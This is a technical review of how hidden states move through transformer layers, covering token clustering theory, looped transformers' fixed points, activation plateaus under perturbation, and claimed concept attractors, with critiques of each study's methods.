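At 90 degrees this is 2/(e^β + 1), or about 0.54 radians per unit of time for β = 1 and about 0.0002 for β = 9. Solving the equation shows that the angle takes about 3 units of time to shrink from 90 to 10 degrees for β = 1, and about 465 for β = 9. Nearly all of the extra time passes at the start, because w rises towards one half as the tokens get closer. If each layer counts as one unit of time, 24 layers would nearly merge the tokens for β = 1 but bring them only a third of a degree closer for β = 9.

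With many tokens and a large β, nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, while the clusters they form hardly affect one another. Geshkovski and colleagues placed tokens at random on a circle and saw them gather into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9. Physicists call such long-lived but temporary arrangements metastable. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* left their existence in general as an open problem, which *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) set out to solve. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, adds that how a model normalises its vectors changes how fast the tokens contract.

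Metastability helps reconcile the theorem with practice. A model would be useless if all its tokens became identical, but a model with finitely many layers can stop long before that. The clusters in its last layer would be attractor-like regions at best, because they would merge if the model had more layers.

The real model closest to the theory is ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that reuses the same weights in all 24 of its layers. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it one paragraph from Wikipedia and recorded the inner product of every pair of tokens at each layer. More and more of the inner products approached 1 towards the last layer, and the clustering grew stronger when they ran the model for 48 layers. The experiment shows that clustering can happen in a trained transformer, but it doesn't show that training causes it, because it tested one prompt in one model and had no untrained network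 for comparison.

### The tokens of one prompt approach each other

The theorem describes how tokens of the same prompt meet at a point, so it doesn't support the idea that different texts with the same meaning share an attractor. With identity matrices, rotating all the starting tokens rotates their entire path. The meeting point can therefore be anywhere on the sphere, and two prompts, such as a sonnet and a lease, will generally have different ones. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that the starting tokens determine where the clusters form in transformers with fixed weights.

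The attractor here is the whole set of states in which the tokens coincide. If a small disturbance separates the tokens, they come back together, but if it moves them all in the same direction, they stay in the new place, because nothing distinguishes the old meeting point from the new one. The set is an attractor manifold in the proper sense, since it has the same structure as the ring of stable states that neuroscientists describe for an animal's heading.

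Models that generate text use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) also finds both clustering and metastable clusters under this kind of attention. With an identity value matrix, the first token never moves because it attends only to itself, so if all the tokens meet, they must meet at its position. Prompts that begin with the same token would then converge to the same point, but only by losing everything that distinguishes them, including their content.

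Some researchers propose that related prompts converge, and model this with affine contractions (maps like 0.5x + 2) towards a centre for each concept. The clustering theorem does not support this hypothesis.

### Attention as one step of memory retrieval

Hopfield's networks suggest another way to find attractors in a transformer. *Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) puts the old and new versions side by side. Let X be a matrix whose columns are the stored patterns. The classical rule, for patterns made up of 1s and −1s, is

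new state = sign(X Xᵀ × state)

The network compares the state with each pattern, adds up the patterns in proportion to how well they match, and rounds every entry to 1 or −1. The modern rule is

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ × state)

Softmax gives the best match a disproportionate share of the weight. As a result, the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, rather than linearly, as it does under the classical rule.

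Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, pointed out that the modern Hopfield update rule is also the formula for attention. The state is the query and the stored patterns are the keys. One attention step is therefore one step of memory retrieval, with the tokens of the current prompt as the memories.

For example, let the patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and start from (0.8, 0.6). With β = 10, the first pattern receives a weight of 0.88 in the first step and 0.9995 in the second, so the state almost reaches that pattern. With β = 1, the weights are 0.55 and then 0.52, and the state converges to the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). The same patterns can therefore have separate attractors or a single blended one, depending on β. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the general result that one update typically retrieves the right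 pattern if the patterns are well separated, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. It also states that patterns that resemble one another share a fixed point near their mean.

Retrieval in one update matters because a transformer layer makes only one update. An attractor, though, is defined by repeating the update with the same memories, and a transformer changes nearly everything between updates. The layer adds the retrieved vector to the old state instead of replacing it, and the feed-forward network then changes the result. The next layer uses new matrices to compare that result with tokens that have also changed. A fixed point of one layer's retrieval rule can therefore be far from any fixed point of the next layer's.

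*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) illustrates the effect of a changing value matrix with a ball on a moving hill. The ball's position x lies between −1 and 1, the hilltop is at r, and the ball's velocity is

(1 − x²)(x − r)

If the hilltop stays put, a ball to the right of it rolls to 1 and a ball to the left rolls to −1, so the hilltop is the border between two basins of attraction. A ball at 0.2 is in the right-hand basin when the hilltop is at 0, but if the hilltop moves to 0.5, the ball is in the left-hand basin, even though the low points haven't moved. If a transformer's layers behave like this, we can't predict much about where a hidden state will be at layer 20 from its basin at layer 10. The only way to find out whether ordinary models do this is to run experiments that push a hidden state and follow it through the remaining layers.

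### Looped transformers and their fixed points

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers many times before it predicts the next token. Many designs put a few ordinary layers before and after the loop and feed the embedded prompt back in on every pass (input injection). For a given prompt, the state then has a fixed size, the update rule never changes, and the process can run indefinitely. The recurrent networks with line attractors had the same advantages for experiments.

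A fixed point of the loop is an attractor only if every state within some distance converges to it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls this property local asymptotic stability.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models. One of them, Retrofitted Llama, was an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama model until other researchers converted it into a looped one by further training.

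| Model | Parameters | Layers in the loop | Usual loops in training | Input injection | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 0.77 billion | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

They gave each model 256 school mathematics problems with worked solutions from the GSM8K dataset and ran the loop 128 times. At every layer, they measured the distance between the hidden states after each loop and those after the last. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so the useful measure is how early it falls. It fell very quickly in three models, but in Ouro the states kept drifting.

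Blayney and colleagues also found that the change in the states from one loop to the next became small, even in Ouro. Small steps therefore do not prove convergence. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit. *Solve the Loop* (2026) introduces *Attractor Models*, which refine a state until one more pass would barely change it. This stopping rule finds an approximate fixed point but does not test whether nearby states would converge to it.

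Ouro was trained with only four loops, so its behaviour over 128 may not reflect normal use. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. As a looped model writes, it normally stores separate keys and values for every loop of every earlier token. If those tokens have settled, the keys and values from the last loop should be able to replace all the others. This substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapsed even at four loops.

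In Huginn, Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its hidden state changed by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Tokens in the same text settled at different loops, and a later token sometimes settled before an earlier one. A token's position correlated only weakly with when it settled (rank correlation 0.14).

Sharing weights does not guarantee a fixed point, and the training method can determine whether one forms. Huang and colleagues trained looped models with exactly five loops. Running the trained models for 64 loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25% when they had adjusted the weights based on all five loops, but by at most 2% when they had used only the last two.

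### Why each prompt has its own fixed point

Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of input injection on untrained 12-layer models, using five random initialisations of each design. Every design was unstable without injection. Most settled with it, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps did not.

They explain part of this by splitting the loop's update into

new state = A × state + B × prompt + nonlinear remainder

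The spectral radius of the matrix A is the largest factor per step by which repeated multiplication by A can stretch a vector in the long run. In the linear part alone, differences between states shrink to zero only if this factor is below 1. Without injection, A is the identity and the factor is exactly 1. In three retrofitted models, it was between 0.45 and 0.52. This analysis ignores the nonlinear remainder, so it cannot prove that a trained model converges. It also does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which also normalise the running state.

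Blayney and colleagues tested this more directly by training small versions of Parcae with the factor fixed by hand, using at most 16 loops. With the factor at 0.25, the model's predictions stayed consistent when it ran for far more loops. With the factor at 1, its hidden states kept growing and its predictions worsened beyond 16 loops.

A one-number example shows that such a fixed point depends on the prompt. Suppose the update is x → 0.5x + e, where e stands for the prompt. Every starting value converges to 6 if e is 3, and to 6.4 if e is 3.2. The contraction erases differences between starting values, but the two end points are twice as far apart as the two values of e.

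Huginn appears to work in a similar way. It starts its loop from random numbers, and Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that its result does not depend on the path taken, which they call path independence. The basin of attraction here is a set of starting states for one prompt, so we can only learn whether a formal request and a casual one reach nearby fixed points by running both and comparing the end points.

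A fixed point also reveals little about the computation that led to it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks until each was perfect on inputs like those in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Measurements from the final loops could not distinguish the models that did well on longer inputs from those that did poorly, because all the models had settled by then.

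### Cycles, orbits and a persona prompt

Even when a looped block has reached a fixed point, the state can still change within each pass. The earlier toy stack of three layers, 0.5x + 2, 3x and 0.5x − 1, settles at 8 when repeated. Every pass then takes the value from 8 to 6, to 18 and back to 8. Blayney and colleagues prove that any looped block at a fixed point goes through the same cycle of states on every pass, although some layers may share a state. In the retrofitted Llama, the last token's hidden state followed nearly the same cycle on every pass.

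Geiping and colleagues had also seen some of Huginn's hidden states fail to settle at a fixed point even from pass to pass. Some followed an orbit that took several passes to complete, and others, which they called sliders, kept moving in one direction. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that in a minority of randomly initialised looped models, the hidden states stay within bounds but never settle.

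To count these cases, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set separately. A token counted as reaching a fixed point if, in at least 90% of loops, its hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its final state. They repeated the count for Huginn with different system prompts (instructions placed before the question). The long prompt, about 125 words, described a warm and thoughtful assistant. To control for length, they replaced all of its tokens with a meaningless padding token.

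| Text before the question | Tokens without a fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short mathematics instruction | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long persona description | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Almost every token reached a fixed point in all four conditions, and exceptions were even rarer in the retrofitted Llama. In Huginn, the persona description made exceptions several times more common, and its length alone does not explain the increase. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn against relying on the exact percentages, but the persona prompt also had the highest share of exceptions under other thresholds. Because padding has no grammar or content, the padding control does not show which feature of the description matters. Attributing the effect to the persona's tone would require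 a comparison with neutral prose of the same length.

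## How does a hidden state move through the layers, and does it return when it is pushed away?

An ordinary transformer makes only one pass through its layers, but researchers can record a hidden state's path, push the state off that path partway through, and see where it ends up. The recorded paths are orderly, and small pushes in early layers often barely change the output. It is harder to show that a pushed state returns to its old path, because a push can also lose its effect in other ways.

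### The shared path

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded the depth trajectories of 50-token chunks of Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*, cut without regard to sentence boundaries. They typically ran 3,000 to 14,000 chunks through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. For each chunk, they kept the last token's hidden state after every layer. This gave them 24 clouds of points, one per layer, with a line through the clouds for each chunk.

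Whatever the passages were about, their lines stayed close to a shared average path, each with its own limited deviation.

Sarfati and colleagues tested how many directions of the hidden state are needed for the model's prediction. At each layer, they kept only the K main directions from a principal component analysis, then compared the final next-token probabilities with the originals using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. With K at 256, the average divergence was about 10% of that between unrelated texts, so 256 of the 1,024 directions are enough for most of the prediction. The main directions turn slightly at each layer, and over the whole path they involve all 1,024 dimensions.

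Mabrok's neighbour-based estimates of intrinsic dimension for other GPT-2 models were roughly a tenth of 256. That figure is likely to be higher because it counts straight directions, and it also depends on how much change in the prediction one tolerates. Sarfati and colleagues call the structure a curved manifold because its main directions turn with depth, but they did not test whether it is smooth.

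### An equation for the bundle

From one layer to the next, the cloud rotates and stretches. Sarfati and colleagues used this to predict where a single state will be at a later layer:

predicted later state = R(later) × Λ × R(now)ᵀ × state now

R(now)ᵀ gives the state's coordinates along the main directions of the present cloud. Λ multiplies each coordinate by the cloud's stretch factor along that direction, and R(later) places the results along the main directions of the later cloud. Suppose a cloud has spreads of 10 and 2 along its two main directions at layer 12, and 20 and 3 at layer 14. The stretch factors are then 2 and 1.5, so for a state with coordinates 5 and 1 at layer 12, the formula predicts coordinates of 10 and 1.5 at layer 14.

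The prediction misses somewhat, partly because the formula uses only the last token's position, while the real layers also draw on the other tokens. Sarfati and colleagues treat the miss as random noise. In each coordinate, it roughly followed a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of

0.64 × e^(0.18 × later layer)

so the variance grows by about 20% per layer. They then turned this into a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that drifts with a current while random collisions knock it about. The current is the rotation and stretching of the cloud, and the collisions stand for whatever the formula leaves out. (The transformer's own layers involve no chance.)

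A simple classifier could barely tell predicted positions from real ones, with an accuracy of 46% to 61% where guessing gives 50%. This is only limited evidence that the formula predicts where each chunk goes, because the formula forces the predicted cloud of positions to have the same spread as the real one in every direction. The two clouds would look alike even if every chunk were in the wrong place within its cloud.

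A related problem is that the variance of the fitted noise depends only on the later layer, so a prediction from one layer back misses by as much as a prediction from ten layers back. In the Langevin equation, noise builds up gradually, and a single layer adds only about a sixth of the fitted variance. The equation therefore describes the cloud better than it describes the path of any one text. *Lines of Thought* itself suggests that a text's meaning lies in how it deviates from the shared path. Similarly, *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) finds that most of a typical update only re-expresses a token's vector, while the computation that affects the output lies mainly in a geometrically distinct remainder.

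Random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of real language, so much of the shared path doesn't depend on meaning or grammar. A linear classifier could still separate the two groups at every layer. In an untrained GPT-2, the trajectories were straight and nearly parallel, and the noise no longer followed the formula. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13 to 24 to random weights, the states moved normally up to layer 12, then only spread out around where they were.

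The same kind of equation, with different constants, also fit Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models. The last layer did not follow the pattern in Mistral 7B or the two Llama 3.2 models.

The clouds of hidden states stretch more and more with each layer, so the states of different texts move apart even though they follow a shared path. The shared path is therefore not evidence of attraction.

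### Speed, correlation and rotation in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2 through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the token's hidden state twice in each of the 32 layers, before attention and before the feed-forward network. This gave 64 steps, which they call sublayers. They call each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state a unit.

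Speed here means the distance between successive hidden states. It was fairly constant in the early layers and then rose, most steeply in the last third of the model. The feed-forward steps were longer than the attention steps. Successive states also pointed in increasingly similar directions, which is possible despite the longer steps because the states themselves get longer. A sideways step of 1 turns a vector of length 5 by about 11 degrees, while a sideways step of 2 turns a vector of length 20 by only about 6 degrees.

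Fernando and Guitchounts also measured how well a unit's value at one sublayer correlates with its value at the next, across the passages. The correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose in later ones. Each layer adds its update to the old value, and this alone produces high correlations. If the update's standard deviation is half that of the old value and the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the old and new values is 0.89. Fernando and Guitchounts nonetheless find the continuity unexpected, because nothing in the design of the residual stream gives individual units a special role.

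Mutual information, a second measure of dependence, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. It also measures nonlinear relations, so Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the relations become simpler and more linear. For two variables that follow bell curves, however, mutual information rises with correlation, so the fall could also come from how they estimated it.

They plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from sublayer to sublayer and counted how many full turns the curve made. The average was 10.74 turns over the 64 sublayers, or about one every six, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They describe the curves as similar to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed cycles that nearby paths move away from.

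The path in this kind of plot tends to rotate whenever the plotted value fluctuates, because the point moves right in the upper half, where the rate of change is positive, and left in the lower half, where it is negative. A random zigzag would therefore also rotate. The near-zero count for shuffled layers suggests that the shuffle kept each value paired with its original rate of change, so the rate no longer matched the direction in which the point moved. A random series with rates computed from its own values would be a more informative control. The turns also often spiralled outwards and had several centres, so "fluctuation" is a safer word than "orbit".

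### Moving a state to a new place

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether the path is stable. They took the two directions along which the states vary most over all passages and sublayers, and laid a grid of typically 10 by 10 points over the plane they define. They ran the model on one prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state with a grid point and followed it for the next 12 sublayers. They call this "teleporting".

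States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best, ending up closer to the undisturbed path and to one another. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far away, and those moved at layer 31 did even worse. But layer 31 is the last layer, so a state moved there has almost no computation left in which to recover.

The paper's abstract places the "attractorlike dynamics" in the lower layers, which does not fit these results well. In a later conference abstract with the same title, Fernando and Guitchounts give a different account of the experiment, in which states moved at layers 0 and 7 are drawn towards their initial positions, while those moved at later layers flow systematically towards other places. Layer 7 is the only layer where states return in both accounts. The conference abstract calls the result preliminary, which seems right.

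Because the experiment used a single prompt, we can't know how much the pattern depends on that sentence. The two-dimensional plane causes a deeper problem, because Fernando and Guitchounts set the other 4,094 directions to their averages when they turned a grid point into a full hidden state. Even a grid point at the original state's position in the plane therefore lacks most of what was specific to the prompt. A state can then return to that position while remaining far from the original state in the other directions.

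The comparison between layers also omits the most useful quantity, how the distance after 12 sublayers compares with the distance just after the move. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleporting may not resemble subtler disturbances and propose adding noise or swapping in states from other texts. Other researchers had already tried both.

### The output stays flat and then switches

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, predicted that a model's output would barely change when its hidden states move slightly away from where real text puts them. They call such a flat region an activation plateau. In their experiments, they gave GPT-2 small ten-token texts and pushed the last token's hidden state near the start of the model.

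Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended this to models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts and recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer, calling the two states A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, but replaced A with a mixture:

A + α(B − A)

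At α = 0 this is the original state, and at α = 1 it is the other prompt's state. For 50 values of α, they measured how far the last layer's hidden state had moved from its position in the undisturbed run, then divided this distance by its value at α = 1.

In one pair, both prompts begin the same sentence about a house at the end of the street, but the first stops after "was very" and the second after "was in". Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. As α increased, the final state hardly moved, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For pairs that Janiak and colleagues considered similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance rose almost linearly with α. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions with a sharp border between them, and that similar prompts probably share one.

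They also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and measured the steepest slope of each curve. This slope is 1 for a straight line and 10 for a curve that rises entirely between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55. It increased with model size and with training, and randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines, so the regions come from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, though later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with a different kind of push.

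The claim that regions correspond to meaning is less secure. It relies on three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and the contrast between them was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. One of the dissimilar pairs differs only in whether someone picks up the phone to call "her" or "him". The two sentences mean nearly the same, but the model's top prediction is "mom" for "her" and a full stop for "him". The regions seem to follow the next token more closely than the meaning. These experiments change only one token's state, so they don't test whether whole prompts with related meanings approach one another.

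In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found plateaus, regions where small pushes have little effect, around the hidden states that GPT-2 produces from real text. As a control, they tested random points drawn from the same overall distribution and found no plateaus around them. This difference suggested to them that the model corrects errors.

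### Pushes along features and pushes along mixtures

Theory gives a reason to expect such correction. Many researchers believe that models use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature faintly activates others. If the layers also compute with these overlapping features, theory predicts that they must suppress the faint activity and preserve the real features. A model should then respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

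In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's hidden state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which this distance crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum distances.

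They obtained most of their candidate features from contrasting prompts. For gender, they took at least 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" and averaged the differences between the hidden states of each pair. Other contrasts included sentiment, register, verb tense, natural languages and programming languages.

They then pushed along mixtures of two directions. Let u and v be the amounts of push along the two directions at the point where the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount needed when pushing in that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve

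uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

With p = 2, this is a quarter of a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure push. As p increases, the curve bulges towards the corner of a square, so a mixture has to be larger to break the plateau. In the limit of large p, each direction has its own threshold, and a push breaks the plateau only when it crosses one of them.

| Directions | Mean exponent p | Median |
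|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for large effects (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The differences between randomly paired texts are the strictest control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed them in the same way as the differences between contrasting prompts, but the paired texts had no shared concept. As the researchers rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The exponent for contrast directions was also above 2 in five other models, at later layers, and when the researchers measured the response by angle or by the change in output probabilities.

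The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture must be about 5% larger than a pure push to break the plateau, compared with 41% in the extreme case. The evidence for the MELBO directions is also weak, because the 95% confidence interval for their mean starts at 2.01. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidate directions lower the exponent. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and moderately misaligned ones gave 2.3 to 2.6.

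An exponent above 2 shows that the model treats these directions differently from their mixtures, but it does not identify the mechanism. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that plateaus could reflect broad basins of attraction, or a process that maps small pushes off the manifold back onto it. If register behaves like the other contrasts, a push towards formal language would be harder for the later layers to suppress than random noise of the same size.

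### Layers that cancel the layer before

Apparent self-correction could also come from something that layers do even without a disturbance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates that different layers add to the same token. Over about 100,000 tokens, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. Updates from layers farther apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

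If two updates have the same length and a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first and otherwise moves the state at right angles to it. This effect is modest, but it is very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, positive or negative.

Patrawala and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It appears mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and then strengthened, so it results from training. The feed-forward networks do most of the cancelling.

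They also tested whether a layer reacts to the one before it by multiplying one layer's update by factors between 0 and 2 and measuring the next layer's response. The next layer opposed the update, and this opposition grew almost linearly with the update's size. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes moved the state in the direction of the missing update, as if replacing it.

To see what gets cancelled, they computed the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. They then made this matrix symmetric and found its eigenvalues. A push of size 1 in a direction with eigenvalue λ has a size of about 1 + λ after the layer. At −1 the push disappears, at 0 it passes through unchanged, and at 0.5 it grows by half. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Among the directions that made up most of the previous layer's update,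 the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and, less often, near 0.5. For pairs of layers without the cancelling pattern, these eigenvalues clustered near 0.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They say they have not tested this idea.

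This could also explain the recovery that Fernando and Guitchounts observed, since both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B. Layers that routinely cancel part of the incoming vector could also cancel part of a teleported state, even if there is no particular state for it to return to. A layer can also cancel a push along its original direction and still leave the state just as far from its old path. For example, it can erase a push of size 1 to the north and add a new one of size 1 to the east. The symmetric matrix records only the change along the original direction, so this would appear as an eigenvalue of −1.

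The cancelling pattern cannot explain every plateau, because GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without it. The pattern also varies with the kind of token. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 cancellations over the layers, while the word "sustainability" triggered 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts. This variation is another reason to match final tokens when comparing poems with reports.

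### What a flat response can mean

A pushed state may converge with the undisturbed one. The difference between them may instead remain in directions that later layers do not use. Or normalisation may reduce the influence of the difference without removing any of it. The model rescales the hidden state to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step. Because the hidden state grows with depth, a difference of constant size becomes a smaller fraction of each successive step's input.

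Suppose a hidden state has length 10, and a researcher pushes it sideways by 1. Without the push, the state would grow to length 100 by the last layer. The three cases below have different hidden states but produce the same output.

| | Distance from the undisturbed state | Angle between the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the push | 1 | 5.7° |
| Last layer, if the states converge | 0.1 | 0.06° |
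| Last layer, if normalisation shrinks the effect | 1 | 0.6° |
| Last layer, if later layers do not use the difference | 10 | 5.7° |

To separate these cases, a researcher can run the same text with and without the push and record the distance and angle between the two hidden states at every layer, using all the dimensions. If the distance shrinks, the states are converging. If the distance holds steady while the angle shrinks, the researcher can magnify the remaining difference at a late layer until the angle is 5.7 degrees again, then run the remaining layers. A change in the output would mean that normalisation had hidden a difference that still mattered. If the output stays the same, but equally large pushes in other directions change it, the remaining layers do not use that direction. A real push may combine these effects, so the test needs many directions and many texts.

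Existing results narrow the possible explanations for plateaus. If later layers never used a direction, pushing the state further along it would not cause a sudden jump. Normalisation alone would weaken small and large pushes in a similar way. The flat stretch followed by a jump therefore requires layers that respond differently to small and large pushes. The lack of plateaus around random points in GPT-2 also counts against any explanation that applies equally to all points. *Activation plateaus* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim) reports, citing Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement, as one would expect if many layers each contribute a little.

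These results are consistent with convergence, but they do not prove it. Janiak and colleagues report distances as a fraction of the distance between two different prompts' outcomes. This fraction would also be close to zero, and the curve flat, if the layers moved different regions far apart without shrinking distances within them.

*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on simple calendar sums, such as which month comes four months after March. Changing only the length of a hidden state did not shift the answer towards the intended month at any layer, while changing only the direction of the last token's state did so in the last third of the layers. A push that mainly lengthens a state can therefore leave the answer unchanged even if no attractor pulls the state back. The error-correction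 test avoids this problem by rotating the state without changing its length, although the state can still grow after the push.

Haim and McNamee also found that changing the state of the starting month, earlier in the prompt, affected the answer mainly when the change was made in the first two thirds of the layers. In this task, the last token seems to receive much of the information that determines the answer fairly late. The plateau experiments push only the last token's state, usually near the start of the model, and leave the other tokens intact. Attention can therefore later supply the last token with the same information as in the undisturbed run. Its state may then really converge because the rest of the prompt moves it there, much as the injected prompt determines the fixed point of a looped model. To find out how much of the return depends on this, researchers would need to push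 the states of all the tokens in a prompt at once.

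## Do inputs with related meaning converge on a shared region?

Experiments that push a hidden state follow one prompt at a time. A broader claim is that requests about the same thing end up in the same region of the model's hidden-state space, however people word them. Several studies have found this, at least for some topics and some kinds of pooling, and some call these regions attractors. None has shown that the layers pull states into those regions.

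### One region for each fictional world

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: the Lord of the Rings, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" have few words in common, but their hidden states were close together at layer 24 of 32. A plot of all 28 prompts showed a cluster for each world.

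The plot uses t-SNE, which draws points on a page so that neighbours in the full space stay neighbours. It can make groups look tighter than they are, and the gaps between its clusters mean little. Chytas and Singh also calculate a number for each layer:

separation = average distance between topic averages − average distance from each prompt to its own topic's average

The distances are cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity). The layer with the greatest separation is the "attractor layer", and the attractor is the average of the topic's hidden states at that layer. The attractor layer is 24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages, 18 for works of literature, and 27 for natural languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is 23 for literature and 22 for programming languages.

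Picking the best of 32 layers always makes the separation look good. It would be fairer to choose the layer using half of the prompts and measure the separation on the other half.

To see what the averages contained, Chytas and Singh multiplied them by the matrix that turns a last-layer hidden state into vocabulary scores. The Harry Potter average favoured "Hogwarts", "wizard" and the pound sign. The Lord of the Rings average favoured "Tolkien", "Auckland" and "NZ", presumably because the films were shot in New Zealand. Some of these tokens appeared in none of the prompts, so the averages hold more than a record of shared words. (The Narnia average also favoured "Tolkien", who was a friend of its author, C. S. Lewis.)

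### A contraction fitted to a cluster

Chytas and Singh explain the clusters with iterated function systems. Each system is a set of contractions applied together, repeatedly, to a set of points. For example, the maps x → x/3 and x → x/3 + 2/3 reduce the interval from 0 to 1 to its first and last thirds. The next round leaves the first and last thirds of each piece, and further rounds approach a fractal set of points. Any other bounded starting set would lead to the same fractal, which is the system's attractor. They hypothesize that a language model contains a collection of these systems, with an attractor for each concept.

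What they actually fit is the simplest case, a single map repeated several times:

new state = M × state + t

Here M is a matrix that must shorten every vector, and t is a fixed vector. For each concept, they look for the M, t and number of repetitions that bring the prompts' starting states closest to their states at the attractor layer. They consider the result a reasonable first approximation.

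A good fit is weak evidence because M has about 16.8 million adjustable entries (4,096 × 4,096), while seven prompts supply only 28,672 numbers to match (7 × 4,096). That is about 585 entries per number. Requiring M to shorten every vector does not solve this problem. Suppose hidden states were single numbers, and two prompts started at 0 and 8 and ended at 3.9 and 4.1. The map x → 0.025x + 3.9 fits both exactly, and it is a contraction with a fixed point at 4. We could find a similar map for any two prompts that end closer together than they began, whatever the layers in between did to them.

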